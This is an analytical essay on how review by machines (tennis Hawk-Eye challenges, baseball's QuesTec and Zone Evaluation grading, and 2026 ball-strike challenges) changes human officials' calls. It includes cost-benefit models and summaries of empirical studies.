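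In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, Shavell (2006) models an extreme case of this idea, using a court whose decisions either side can appeal. Suppose the correct award is $100,000, an appeal costs each side $10,000, and the judge would like to award $150,000. The losing side will appeal any award above $110,000, because the higher court will reduce it to $100,000, which saves more than the appeal costs. The judge therefore awards $110,000 and nobody appeals. The threat of appeal has moved the award $40,000 closer to the correct one, even though the higher court has reversed nothing.

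In that model, the judge's response to review always makes review more valuable. The judge knows the right answer but would prefer to depart from it, so pressure from review can only move the decision closer to it. A tennis official, by contrast, doesn't know where the ball landed, so making one mistake less attractive pushes the official towards the other, which may harm the organisation more.

### When the response makes review worth less

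With free remedies, the difference between the two estimates per 100 close calls is

100 × (B_resp − B_fixed) = −0.39w_in + 1.57w_out.

The first term is the harm from the extra mistaken "in" calls that review leaves standing, and the second is the gain from the mistaken "out" calls that officials no longer make. The two are equal when a mistaken "in" call does about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call. Above that ratio, the fixed-decision estimate overstates the value of review, even though fewer total mistakes remain than it predicts.

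This threshold changes when reversing a call does not undo the harm. Suppose reversing a mistaken "in" does no harm, but a reversed "out" does as much harm as one left standing, because the players must replay a point that one of them had nearly won. Preventing a mistaken "out" is then worth more, since reversing it no longer helps. A mistaken "in" would have to do about five times as much harm as a mistaken "out" before the response to review made review less valuable.

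In tennis, a mistaken "in" is not obviously four times as bad as a mistaken "out", since either can give the point to the wrong player. In other work, one mistake is often much worse than the other. Almog and colleagues give the examples of missing a disease compared with diagnosing it in a healthy patient, and of convicting an innocent defendant compared with acquitting a guilty one. People under review won't necessarily move away from the mistake that matters more to their organisation, because their own discomfort may come mainly from the other one.

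Whether any of this changes the decision to buy a review system depends on the price. Scientific American's *Working Knowledge* reported in July 2007 that setting up and running Hawk-Eye cost $40,000 to $50,000 a week for each court. Almog and colleagues take the higher figure and assume 25 matches per court each week, with 25 close calls per match. That comes to 625 close calls a week, at $80 each.

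The three sets of losses in the table lead to conflicting advice about the same $50,000 charge. The benefits are totals for the 625 calls, in 2007 dollars.

| Loss from a mistake left standing | Cost of remedying a reversed mistake | Fixed-decision benefit | Response benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 for either kind | None | $46,000: don't buy | $60,800: buy |
| $6,000 for either kind | $6,000 | $0: don't buy | $53,100: buy |
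| $4,000 for "in", $400 for "out" | None | $51,800: buy | $46,000: don't buy |

In the first row, buying is worthwhile if the loss per mistake is at least $2,174 under the fixed-decision estimate, or $1,645 under the response estimate. In the second row, a reversal saves nothing because the remedy costs as much as the mistake. All the benefit comes from the 1.42 mistakes per 100 close calls that officials no longer make, so buying is worthwhile only if the loss per mistake is at least about $5,650.

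Almog and colleagues use the case in the last row to show how officials' response to review can count against adopting it. The tournament would expect to gain $1,800 if its officials made calls as before, but it loses about $4,000 once they call more close balls in.

The only benefit counted in these examples is fewer mistakes. Scientific American also reported that fans seemed to enjoy the drama of challenges and that stadium owners were finding sponsors, such as Canon and Sony, to pay for the system. A tournament with a sponsor might reasonably have bought Hawk-Eye without deciding how much a wrong call mattered.

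### How firm the numbers are

The 32% and the four-to-one ratio come from raw counts, in which initial mistakes fall by 1.42 per 100 close calls. Almog and colleagues report an adjusted fall of only 1.1, which is not statistically significant.

Suppose officials had not become more accurate, and the 0.59 extra mistaken "in" calls per 100 had simply replaced 0.59 mistaken "out" calls. The response estimate would then be 3.75 mistakes removed, only 2% more than the fixed-decision estimate. The response would make review less valuable if a mistaken "in" did just 1.2 times as much harm as a mistaken "out". The claim that officials' behaviour adds about a third to the value of review therefore depends on an improvement in accuracy that the study cannot establish.

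A small change in where the balls landed also affects the raw counts. Of the balls within 100 mm of the line, 54.7% were in without review and 53.2% with it. When more balls land out, officials have more chances to make a mistaken "in" call, even if they judge each ball as before. If the mix had stayed the same, mistaken "in" calls would have risen by 0.40 per 100 instead of 0.59. The 32% hardly changes, but the four-to-one ratio becomes about 5.4 to one. In the example with losses of $4,000 and $400, the response benefit rises to about $48,800, still too little to cover the charge.

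The correction fractions depend on when players choose to challenge, so they are less stable than they look in the formulas. *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues, 2012) examines 2,008 challenges from 2006 to 2008. Players were more willing to challenge on important points and when saving a challenge was worth less to them, but they still challenged less often than they should have if their only aim was to win the match. Giving players more challenges would probably raise both correction fractions, and officials might change their calls again in response.

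Both estimates also apply the fractions of mistakes corrected under review to the mistakes officials made before review was introduced. If those earlier mistakes were easier or harder to spot, review would have corrected a different share of them, because a player is more likely to notice that a ball was 80 mm out than that it was 5 mm out.

Officials' response to review may change over time. The shift towards "in" looked larger later in the review period than earlier, so a calculation based on the first year could have been out of date by the third. The formulas also leave out effects on skill and morale. A count of this year's mistakes will not include the harm done when an official loses skill through working with a machine or resigns because of public corrections. Almog and colleagues add that if the people who most dislike correction leave, a study of those who remain could understate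 how strongly the original staff would have responded.

A more immediate difficulty is that an organisation considering review doesn't yet know E₁. It can measure the mistakes its workers make now and test the machine on those mistakes, but it can only learn how people decide under the threat of reversal by running a trial in which the machine really can reverse their decisions.

### A reviewer that is sometimes wrong

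So far the machine has never reversed a correct call. To allow for that, let G₀ be the share of all calls that are correct "in" calls without review, and G₁ the share with it. Let φ be the fraction of them that review wrongly reverses, and v the cost of each wrongful reversal. Define the same quantities for correct "out" calls. Adding up both kinds of call, the estimates become

B_fixed − sum of φG₀v and B_resp − sum of φG₁v.

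A wrongful reversal replaces a correct call with the opposite, mistaken one. Reversing a correct "in" call rules an in ball out, so v for that call is at least w_out. Reversing a correct "out" call rules an out ball in, so v is at least w_in, plus the harm from any dispute over the interrupted point.

Even a small φ matters because officials get most calls right. With review in place, they made about seven correct close calls for every mistake. If review wrongly reversed 1% of the correct ones, it would create 0.88 new mistakes per 100 close calls. With equal losses and free remedies, the response estimate would fall from 4.86 to 3.99. At a φ of about 5.6%, review would do as much harm as good.

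A challenge system gives correct calls some protection from machine errors. A correct call is reversed only if a player challenges it and the machine then gets it wrong, so φ is the product of those two chances. Players seldom have reason to challenge a call that looked right to them. If the same machine checked every call, it would have many more opportunities to reverse a correct one.

The tennis data can't be used to estimate φ, because Almog and colleagues treat Hawk-Eye's answer as the truth. If Hawk-Eye wrongly reversed a correct call, their data would record an official's mistake and a successful correction. The assumption is reasonable for the best line-calling systems, which have to pass tests set by the sport's governing bodies. The International Tennis Federation's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026) requires a top-tier system to get every call right within 100 mm of the line,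 with a tolerance of 5 mm. When used for review, the system may miss or wrongly decide no more than one call in 120 hours of operation.

The requirements for cheaper systems are much lower. For balls within 25 mm of the line, the ITF requires 80% accuracy in the middle tier and, in the lowest tier, 75% on lines running the length of the court and 65% on lines running across it. The professional officials in the tennis study were right on about 68% of balls within 20 mm before they had review. A machine that barely met the lowest standard might therefore be no better than those officials on the closest calls, although tournaments that use these machines may have less skilled officials or none.

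Reviewers in other fields also make mistakes. For part of the 2024–25 football season, the Premier League found that 66 of the 70 interventions by its video referees were correct reversals.

In German breast screening, an AI system warned radiologists when it found signs of cancer in a scan they had read as normal, and they could accept or reject the warning. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists accepted 1,077 of these warnings, which led to 541 recalls for further tests. Of those recalls, 204 led to a cancer diagnosis and 337 did not. Although the warnings led to more unnecessary recalls than cancer diagnoses, they could still be well worth having, because a missed cancer is usually far worse than an unnecessary recall.

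An unreliable reviewer may also change initial decisions differently, so the value of E₁ from tennis could be a poor guide. Almog and colleagues point out that workers can reasonably blame a reversal on the machine if it often makes mistakes. In Shavell's model, judges who cannot predict an appeal court's ruling aim for the decision they expect it to make on average. If that differs from the correct decision, the threat of appeal pushes them towards the wrong answer, and having no appeals may be better.

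## Baseball umpires graded by cameras but not overruled, 2001 to 2025

For 25 seasons, Major League Baseball used cameras to grade its umpires' ball-strike calls. Unlike reviews in tennis, the grades never changed a call. The share of ball-strike calls that umpires got wrong fell by more than half between 2008 and 2025, but it is much less clear how much of that improvement came from the grading.

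### The call and the zone

The rulebook's strike zone is 17 inches wide, the width of home plate. Its top is midway between the batter's shoulders and the top of the uniform pants, and its bottom is at the hollow beneath the kneecap. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball passes through it. The plate umpire judges about 150 pitches a game, some of them travelling at 100 miles an hour.

The zone umpires call has never quite matched that box. *Umpire Analytics*, a 2017 survey by the sports economist Brian Mills, describes it as closer to an oval that bulges past the sides of the plate and leaves out the corners.

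Most calls are easy because most pitches that batters let go by are not close to the edge of the strike zone. The economist Tobias Moskowitz estimated that umpires were right less than 70% of the time on pitches within two inches of the edge, at a time when their overall accuracy was close to 90%.

### From discs to online reports

In the 1990s the league office wanted every umpire to call the same strike zone, and it asked club officials to chart pitches by hand. The umpires' union resisted central control. In 1999 most major-league umpires submitted resignations as a bargaining tactic, and the league unexpectedly accepted them. The union collapsed, and in 2001 the league began installing QuesTec cameras.

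QuesTec started in a few ballparks and later reached 13 of the 30. Cameras high in the stadium tracked the ball, and *Measurement in Sports* adds that others at field level measured the zone for each batter. After the game, the league sent the umpire a disc showing the location of every pitch and the call. Some discs never arrived, and umpires didn't have to look at the ones that did. The umpire Jerry Crawford said he threw his straight in the trash. The league allowed a margin for error in the grades and agreed not to hire or fire anyone based on QuesTec alone.

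In 2009 a system called Zone Evaluation replaced QuesTec. It covered every ballpark and gave umpires a detailed online report after each game. By then anyone could download the location of each pitch and grade the umpires independently, and ESPN had been showing a strike-zone graphic on its broadcasts since about 2001. The public could therefore see umpires' mistakes for most of this period, though nobody could reverse them.

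### Did the cameras reduce racial bias?

When only some ballparks had QuesTec, researchers could compare the same umpires' calls with and without it. *Strike Three* (Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues, 2011) used this comparison to look for racial bias. It classified umpires and pitchers as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian and examined more than 3.5 million pitches from 2004 to 2008, a little over half of which needed a call. Of the pitches that needed a call, umpires called 32.0% strikes when they shared the pitcher's race or ethnicity and 31.5% when they didn't. The gap was not statistically significant after adjustments for the game situation and the usual tendencies of each umpire, pitcher and batter.

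In ballparks without QuesTec, umpires were 0.59 percentage points more likely to call a strike when the pitcher shared their race or ethnicity. In ballparks with QuesTec, the figure was significantly lower, by 1.07 points, which left those pitchers at a disadvantage of about half a point. The bias also disappeared in front of large crowds and when the next call could end the batter's turn because he had two strikes or three balls.

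The effect is small. At about 75 called pitches per team per game, 0.59 points comes to roughly one extra strike every two games. The gap also reversed, which is odd because cameras that only made umpires fairer should have brought it to zero. Umpires may have overcompensated. Mills describes a similar result from Moskowitz and L. Jon Wertheim, who found that umpires favoured the home team in parks without QuesTec and the visitors in parks with it. The reversal could also reflect imprecise estimates.

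Two later studies challenged the finding. Jeff Hamrick and John Rasp analysed more than 13 million pitches from 1989 to 2010 and found no significant racial bias of this kind, with or without QuesTec. In *Further Examination of Potential Discrimination Among MLB Umpires*, Tainsky, Mills and Winfree (2012) analysed 8.3 million pitches from 1997 to 2008. They found an advantage for pitchers of the umpire's own race only when they did not control for differences among individual pitchers, among umpires and among years.

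They traced most of the disagreement to one modelling choice. Both studies estimate each pitcher's usual rate of called strikes, because some pitchers get more than others. Tainsky and colleagues estimate one rate per pitcher for all ballparks and find that QuesTec made no significant difference to racial bias. Parsons and colleagues estimate separate rates for parks with and without QuesTec and find that it did make a significant difference.

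Michael Wenz, an economist who reviewed all three studies in Baseball Prospectus' *Caught Looking*, saw a case for two rates, because players and umpires may each have reacted to the cameras in their own way. Pitchers threw closer to the middle of the zone in QuesTec parks in 2007 and 2008. But estimating twice as many rates leaves less data for each, and the data on minority umpires were already thin. The original study had 91 White umpires, five Hispanic and six Black. Once the model allows for each pitcher's usual rate, the test depends on how those eleven umpires differed from the rest. One of them, Laz Diaz, made about a tenth of their calls, and the two research teams classified him differently.

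The result is weak evidence that cameras reduce bias because it is based on so few umpires. The studies also mostly had to compare how often umpires called strikes, instead of counting their mistakes, because pitch locations were not public before 2007.

### Shirking, directives and feedback

Economists say employees shirk when they do what is comfortable instead of what the employer wants. An umpire might shirk by giving in to players and managers who complain about calls. Bradbury (2019), in *Monitoring and Employee Shirking*, compared parks with and without QuesTec cameras and found that the cameras reduced shirking to some extent. But when the league told umpires to change the strike zone, umpires in parks without cameras responded strongly too. Bradbury concludes that the league's older methods were already working. Supervisors watched the umpires, and the job paid well enough that losing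 it would hurt. By 2021 senior umpires could earn $450,000 or more, according to Boston University's *POV*.

Comparing ballparks with and without cameras could miss the cameras' effect on umpires. An umpire who learned a new zone from QuesTec's discs would presumably also use it in parks without cameras, so calls could change in both kinds of park and still look alike.

*Technological innovations in monitoring and evaluation* (Mills, 2017) gives the technology more credit, finding that umpires across the league improved around the times the league introduced new monitoring and, later, better training and feedback. Their accuracy rose from 85.35% in 2008 to 89.0% in 2014. Newer umpires improved more than experienced ones, perhaps because they were still competing for permanent contracts, had better eyesight, or were more willing to learn from the reports.

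The two economists disagree most about the years just after 2001. Between 2000 and 2002, the rate of called strikes rose by 5% across the league, and Mills links the rise to QuesTec. But QuesTec was in only a few ballparks at the time, and the league was also telling umpires to call a more uniform zone. These facts fit Bradbury's account better, unless umpires carried what they learned from park to park.

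For the later years, the two findings are compatible because Bradbury asks whether umpires did what the league wanted, while Mills asks how often they were right. An umpire can be willing to call the rulebook zone and still not know that he is missing low strikes. Umpires improved most on those pitches. In 2008 they called strikes on about 25% of pitches at the bottom border of the zone, and by 2015 on more than 60%.

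Mills's figures also show that umpires became better at telling balls from strikes and did not just move their threshold for calling a strike. They correctly called 87.8% of true strikes in 2015, up from 78.7%, and 90.7% of true balls, up from 88.4%. A change in threshold alone would have lowered one of these percentages. Sensitivity, measured by d′, rose from about 1.99 to 2.49. This was much larger than the uncertain rise in tennis, although the tennis figures include only balls near the line and the baseball improvement took longer. Umpires evidently did not need the threat of being overruled to improve this much.

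### Why accuracy kept rising

Umpires got 84.1% of ball-strike calls right in 2008, according to the statistics site FanGraphs. Its *Strike Zone Update Part 2* (2025) reports that accuracy passed 92% in 2021, reached 92.81% in 2023, and fell to 92.53% in 2024. Accuracy then rose to a record 92.83% in 2025, according to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*. Umpires made 10.9 mistakes per game that year, and would have made about 24 on the same number of calls at the 2008 rate. On pitches within one ball's width of the edge, they were right 82.2% of the time in 2025.

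Better measurement may explain some of the rise in accuracy. The early tracking system could misplace a pitch by about half an inch, and operators set the top and bottom of each batter's zone by hand, so some of the mistakes recorded in 2008 were probably correct calls. The league has changed its tracking system twice since then, but accuracy did not jump unusually with the first change in 2017, which suggests that new equipment was not the main cause.

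Retirements can explain only a small part of the rise in umpires' accuracy. *On the Association of Umpire Performance with Age and Experience in MLB* (Post, Li and Zimmerman, 2026) covered 18,682 games from 2015 to 2023 and found that younger umpires were more accurate in any given year. The gap between a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old was 1.7 percentage points in 2015 and 1.1 in 2023. Replacing every 60-year-old with a 30-year-old would therefore have raised accuracy by less than two points, while the total rise since 2008 was almost nine.

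The umpires who stayed improved as well. Those who started before 2000 gained about as much between 2015 and 2023 as those who started later. This differs from Mills's finding for the earlier years, perhaps because by 2015 the newer umpires had less left to learn. Post and colleagues think younger umpires do better mainly because the league now trains recruits better. Umpires who joined after 2017 averaged more than 93% accuracy in their first season. The league also selects recruits more carefully. Rieker says in SABR's *Interview with Rich Rieker, Director of Umpire Development* that the league has each candidate's minor-league ball-strike data before it hires anyone.

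Once umpires have a permanent job, accuracy seems to have little effect on their careers. Post and colleagues could not find one major-league umpire fired for poor performance in the previous decade. They say the best performers get the most important games, but Mills cites a 2014 analysis in which Ben Lindbergh found almost no relationship between ball-strike accuracy and postseason assignments. Mills suggests umpires may take pride in getting calls right.

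Feedback is the most plausible remaining explanation for the improvement among established umpires, who had little to gain or lose from their grades. They received a verdict on every pitch they judged, whereas tennis officials learned from the screen only about the few calls that players challenged. But this conclusion rests on ruling out other explanations, because every ballpark has had Zone Evaluation since 2009 and there are no ungraded umpires to compare with. The public data and television graphics would also have given umpires a reason to improve even without a report from the league.

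### A new margin for error in 2025

In December 2024, the league and the umpires' union reached a labour agreement that changed how the league grades calls near the edge of the strike zone. The league had been excusing mistakes on pitches up to two inches outside the zone, according to an updated FanGraphs article. Under the agreement, it excuses them only within three-quarters of an inch of the edge, inside or outside the zone. The Athletic initially reported that the old margin also applied on both sides of the edge, but later corrected this.

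The correction matters because it changes what an umpire in doubt should do. Under the old rule, an umpire who called a strike on a pitch that missed by an inch was not marked down, but one who called a ball on a pitch that clipped the zone by half an inch was, so "strike" was the safer call. Under the new rule, the league marks the first call as a mistake and excuses the second. In the model, this raises the penalty for a mistaken strike and lowers it for a mistaken ball, so umpires should need to be surer of a strike before calling one. If the margin had shrunk equally on both sides, as first reported, umpires would have no obvious reason to favour either call.

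Umpires started calling more balls, although Sports Illustrated noted that the league had not told them to call a smaller zone. In the opening month they called balls on 12.8% of pitches that were in the zone, the highest rate for that month since 2017, according to Bleacher Report (2025). Over the full season, accuracy inside the zone fell by 1.7 percentage points. Since overall accuracy rose by 0.3 points and 68% of calls were on pitches outside the zone, accuracy outside it must have risen by about 1.2 points. CBS Sports' *MLB changed its evaluation of umpires, leading to fewer called strikes* (2025) reported that a league official told The Athletic early-season accuracy was the highest ever. Pitchers and catchers complained, also correctly, that they were losing strikes.

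Early in the season, 44.9% of the called pitches near the edge were in the zone, the highest share in ten years, yet umpires called only 42.7% of these edge pitches strikes, the lowest share on record. A change in the pitches cannot explain the shift, because more pitches in the zone should have led to more called strikes.

The new grading margin may not explain all of the 2025 drop in accuracy inside the zone. Accuracy there had also fallen in each of the three previous seasons, though by less. In spring training that year, umpires had also worked games in which players could challenge their calls, which may have affected how they called the edges. But the timing, size and direction of the change all fit the new grading rule. Private grades can apparently change how umpires call balls and strikes even when no call can be overturned. Umpires were already leaning towards "ball" when regular-season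 challenges began in 2026.

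## Baseball's ball-strike challenges in 2026

In 2026 Major League Baseball let players challenge ball-strike calls in regular-season games for the first time, so a machine could now reverse the umpire in front of the crowd. Umpires called far fewer strikes on pitches just outside the zone than in earlier seasons, but their ability to tell balls from strikes improved no faster than before. The league also redefined the strike zone that year, which makes it hard to say how much of the change came from automated review.

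The plate umpire still calls every pitch. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call, and they must decide without help from the dugout. According to *The ABC's of ABS* (Eggers, 2026), they have two seconds to tap their cap or helmet. A stadium screen then shows where the ball crossed the plate, and the call stands or changes within a few seconds. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the call stands. A team that begins an extra inning with no challenges left gets one.

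Reversing a call is simpler in baseball than in tennis, where a mistaken "out" stops a rally that nobody can restart. In baseball a reversal usually just corrects the count, whether the umpire wrongly called a ball or a strike. If umpires come to favour one of those calls under review, it is probably not because mistakes in the other are harder to correct.

The machine's strike zone is a flat rectangle, 17 inches wide, at the middle of home plate. Its bottom is at 27% of the batter's height and its top at 53.5%, so for a six-foot batter it runs from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle. Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) points out that the challenge system appears to have no margin for error. The league's 2025 rules for grading umpires excused mistakes within three-quarters of an inch of the edge, so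 the machine can publicly reverse a call that would not have counted against the umpire under those rules. Eggers puts the tracking system's median error at under 0.2 inches, so the machine may be wrong on some of the closest calls.

Two weeks into the season, Ken Rosenthal of The Athletic reported that some umpires were privately angry about having to meet this "near-impossible standard", according to Bleacher Report's *New MLB Rumors Reveal Umps 'Quietly Stewing'* (2026). Dale Scott, a retired major-league umpire, told Eggers that it would be hard "to be critiqued in real time", especially with two or three challenges in one batter's turn. These accounts suggest that a public reversal is hard on an umpire even when it leads to the right call. They are thin evidence about umpires in general, because Scott never worked under the system and Rosenthal's umpires were anonymous.

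### Which mistakes players challenge

Players made 10,557 challenges over the regular season, or 4.35 per game, and the machine reversed 5,686 calls, or 54%, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters won 49%, and pitchers, who seldom challenged, won 40%. Players challenged roughly 3% of ball-strike calls. They challenged slightly more often in the playoffs. In *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason*, Blum (2026) counted 121 challenges in the first 25 playoff games, or 4.8 per game, of which 71 succeeded.

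The success rate is a poor measure of umpires' accuracy, because players need less confidence to challenge when more is at stake. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) contrasts two called strikes, each with two outs in the first inning and both challenges still available. Starling Marte took a third strike on a full count (three balls and two strikes) with runners on first and second. Reversing that call would load the bases instead of ending the inning. Nathaniel Lowe successfully challenged the first pitch of his turn at bat with nobody on base, which changed the count from one strike to one ball. Even a doubtful challenge may be worth making in Marte's position, but in Lowe's a failed one would waste a challenge that the team might need later.

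Players seem to follow this logic. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) covers 4,452 challenges up to mid-June. Challenges on the first pitch of a batter's turn succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 38% on a full count. Teams with both challenges left won 60% of the challenges they made in the first inning but 36% in the ninth, when an unused challenge was about to expire. A larger share of an umpire's challenged calls can therefore be upheld late in a game even if the umpire has not become more accurate.

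Players also let many mistakes stand. Lee and colleagues examined 146,725 calls that a team could have challenged and found that players challenged 5% of them. The table shows how often players challenged when the umpire was wrong by one to three inches (a baseball is 2.9 inches wide). The study's data include 8,447 challenges up to 24 August, 53.6% of which succeeded.

| Umpire's mistake | Who can benefit from a challenge | Share challenged |
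|---|---|---|
| Called a strike on a pitch outside the zone | Batting team | About 19% to 30% |
| Called a ball on a pitch inside the zone | Fielding team | About 31% to 65% |

One reason is that players can't see exactly where the pitch crossed the plate. Lee and colleagues built two models to predict the chance that the machine would reverse a call. The first used the pitch's exact position, and the second used only information a player could have had when deciding whether to challenge. Each month's predictions came from models trained on earlier months. Across the middle of the range of predicted chances, challenge rates varied by only about 6 percentage points with the first model but by about 21 points with the second. Players seem to challenge calls that look wrong to them, and they probably misjudge some of the same pitches that umpires do.

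Teams with one challenge left were about as willing to challenge a call as teams with two, except when a reversal looked likely. In those cases, teams with two challenged somewhat more often.

The machine reverses every mistaken call that a player challenges, so the challenge rates in the table are also the fractions of mistakes that get corrected. They show that a mistaken ball is more likely to be publicly reversed than a mistaken strike of the same size. In the cost model, an umpire who minds a reversal more than a mistake that stands should therefore lean towards "strike", while one who is relieved when the machine corrects a mistake should lean towards "ball". Umpires leaned towards "ball", so a simple wish to avoid being overruled does not explain this, just as it does not explain the tennis officials' shift towards "in".

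The risk of correction also depends on who is playing. Among catchers with at least 75 challenges, J.T. Realmuto of Philadelphia had the highest success rate, 81%, according to the Associated Press. Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, estimates that challenges left Cincinnati 16.8 runs better off over the season and Cleveland 13.4 runs worse off. An umpire who relied on players to catch mistakes would find some much better at it than others.

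### The boundary moved inward

Lee and colleagues compared 4,114,256 ball-strike calls by 141 umpires between 2015 and August 2026 to find out whether umpires' initial calls had changed. When a challenge had overturned a call, they used the umpire's original call. The tracking data gave each pitch's position at the front of home plate through 2025 and at the middle in 2026, so they used each earlier pitch's speed and acceleration to calculate where it had crossed the middle. They then measured every pitch against the 2026 strike zone, even if a different zone had applied at the time.

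Pitches near an edge reveal most about an umpire's boundary, so the researchers kept those within three inches of one edge and away from the corners. That left 842,456 pitches. At each edge they fitted the curve

chance of a strike call = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ)).

In this formula, d is the pitch's distance inside the edge in inches, with negative values for pitches outside. The umpire is equally likely to call a ball or a strike on a pitch α inches outside the edge, so α gives the position of the boundary. The width σ measures how gradually calls change from "ball" to "strike" around that boundary, so a smaller σ means sharper judgment. From one width outside the boundary to one width inside, the chance of a strike call rises from 27% to 73%.

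The researchers adjusted for the count, the umpire, the batter's height and whether the batter and pitcher were left- or right-handed. They also adjusted for differences between each season's official zone and the 2026 zone.

Both the boundary and the width had been changing for years, so comparing 2026 only with 2025 would mix the effect of review with changes already under way. Lee and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 11 seasons from 2015 to 2025, extended it to 2026, and checked whether 2026 fell within the range expected from normal variation between seasons.

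For the zone as a whole, the boundary was further in than the trend predicted. The same was true at the bottom, inside (nearest the batter) and outside edges, but not at the top. The biggest departures from the trend were at the bottom and outside edges, where umpires had been most generous to pitchers. Front Office Sports (2026) reported that the vast majority of challenges in the first four days of the season were on pitches below the zone, which are harder to judge from behind the catcher.

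The width stayed close to its forecast at every edge, so there is no sign of a safety-net effect or extra care. However, the forecast is based on only 11 annual figures, so a small change could easily go undetected.

The effect on mistakes was lopsided. The next table shows the share of pitches near an edge that umpires called incorrectly, as measured by the 2026 strike zone.

| Type of pitch | Outside the zone but called a strike: 2015–25 average, then 2026 | Change | Inside the zone but called a ball: 2015–25 average, then 2026 | Change |
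|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9%, 25.0% | −40.3% | 15.3%, 15.4% | +0.5% |
| Sinker | 43.7%, 25.6% | −41.5% | 14.7%, 14.5% | −1.3% |
| Cutter | 44.1%, 26.8% | −39.2% | 15.5%, 14.8% | −4.4% |
| Slider | 45.1%, 27.8% | −38.4% | 14.9%, 15.1% | +1.4% |
| Curveball | 43.5%, 29.2% | −32.8% | 14.3%, 15.5% | +8.1% |
| Changeup | 40.8%, 20.2% | −50.5% | 13.3%, 18.1% | +36.1% |

Mistaken strikes fell significantly below their earlier trend for every type of pitch. Mistaken balls departed significantly from their trend only on changeups (slower pitches thrown to look like fastballs), where they rose.

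An inward move should by itself make mistaken balls more common, but most of those figures barely changed because the table compares 2026 with an 11-year average, and umpires' judgment had been getting sharper throughout those years. On four-seam fastballs, for example, the average width was 1.00 inch in 2015–25 and 0.82 inches in 2026, in line with the trend.

A made-up example shows how the two changes combine. Suppose an umpire's boundary lies half an inch outside the edge of the zone and has a width of one inch. This umpire calls a strike on 50% of pitches half an inch outside the zone and on 82% of those one inch inside it. Moving the boundary to the edge lowers these figures to 38% and 73%, so mistaken strikes become rarer and mistaken balls more common. If the width also shrinks to 0.8 inches, the figures become 35% and 78%. This sharper judgment reduces mistaken strikes a little further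 and undoes about half of the increase in mistaken balls.

The count still influenced umpires' calls under the challenge system. Umpires called the widest zone with three balls and no strikes and the tightest with two strikes and no balls, a pattern that Green and Daniels documented long before challenges. The boundary moved inward in all four of the counts that Lee and colleagues show. This brought it closer to the machine's zone with three balls and no strikes, but could have taken it further away with two strikes and no balls, when it was already tight. If umpires rely on what they expect pitchers to throw, as Molyneux argued, there is no particular reason to expect the threat of reversal to stop them.

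Favouritism towards established players, however, seems to have shrunk. Before 2026, batters often chosen for the league's annual All-Star Game generally got a smaller strike zone than other batters, and star pitchers tended to get a larger one. These differences narrowed in 2026, most clearly among batters. Reputation doesn't affect the machine's calls, so an umpire who favours a star now risks a reversal. But the league had also given umpires a more exact zone to aim for, which could have had the same effect.

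### What else changed in 2026

Every major-league umpire came under review at the same time, so the only comparison is with earlier seasons. Several other things also changed between those seasons and 2026.

The biggest other change was to the definition of the strike zone. Its top and bottom are now set at fixed percentages of a batter's height, and knowing this might lead an umpire to call pitches differently even if nobody could challenge. Lee and colleagues adjust their boundary estimates for changes in the official zone, but the mistake rates in the table use the 2026 zone for all seasons. Some earlier calls counted as mistakes may have been correct under the rules at the time, so part of the fall in mistaken strikes could come from the new definition.

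The redefinition explains the change at the sides less convincingly, and something else probably moved the boundary at the outside edge. The official zone was 17 inches wide before and after 2026, so umpires had no narrower official width to learn. The old three-dimensional zone did include curveballs that clipped only its front, but umpires usually called those pitches balls anyway.

Review may not have caused the shift in 2026, because umpires had already begun calling more balls in 2025, after the league changed its grading. The forecast for 2026 came from a straight line through 11 seasons, which adapts slowly to a jump in the last one. If the boundary had moved inward in 2025 and stayed there, the forecast would have included only about 36% of the move, and the other 64% would look like a new departure from the trend. Such a jump would also make the forecast less certain, and so make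 a significant result harder to obtain, but part of what Lee and colleagues found in 2026 may still be due to the previous year's private grades.

Umpires may also have had help during games. Fox News (2026) quotes Jeff Passan of ESPN as saying that umpires have a two-way microphone and that the system's operator can tell them when they are calling strikes slightly off the plate. It is unclear how many umpires use this help, how often, or whether the league requires it. Such advice would move umpires' strike zones towards the machine's even without the threat of reversal, and would make their initial calls a little less independent of the machine than the challenge rules suggest.

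Players changed their behaviour too. Fox News reported that walks, which batters earn by taking four balls, were on a record pace, and attributed this to umpires calling fewer strikes and batters becoming more patient. Joe Espada, Houston's manager, told the Associated Press that choosier batters were forcing pitchers to throw into the zone more aggressively. Lee and colleagues compare pitches at the same distance from the zone's edge, which removes most of the effect of any change in the mix of pitches. If Espada is right, umpires should also have come to expect more strikes and so called more of the doubtful pitches strikes, but they called fewer.

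Overall accuracy figures do little to settle the matter because the way people measure accuracy also changed. Fox News called umpires more accurate than ever. Umpire Scorecards, which grades umpires independently, warned that its accuracy figure might fall by a percentage point or two even if umpires did nothing differently. Before 2026, it counted a call as a mistake only when the call was almost certainly wrong. Dropping that requirement adds about 1.5 mistakes per 100 calls, and applying the new zone to earlier seasons adds about another 0.5.

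The evidence that umpires moved their boundary is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the threat of reversal made them do it. Unlike the tennis officials, baseball umpires mostly stopped making the mistake they had made too often. One would expect the same change even without the threat of reversal, if umpires had learned exactly where the zone was and that the league now meant to enforce it.

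### How umpires responded to a reversal

Comparing calls within a single game avoids most of these problems, because the zone, the umpire and the grading rules stay the same. Lee and colleagues used 59,076 pitches from 2026 to test whether umpires moved the boundary of their strike zone after a reversal. If the machine changes a ball to a strike, the umpire's zone was too tight at that edge and should expand, and if it changes a strike to a ball, the zone should shrink. As in the tennis study, they compared reversals with challenges where the machine upheld the call.

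After the machine changed a ball to a strike, umpires called a larger zone at the edge in question for the rest of the game (p = 0.014). After it changed a strike to a ball, they called a slightly smaller zone there, but chance could easily explain that result (p = 0.145). The zone did not change significantly at the other three edges, and umpires' calls did not become consistently sharper or less sharp.

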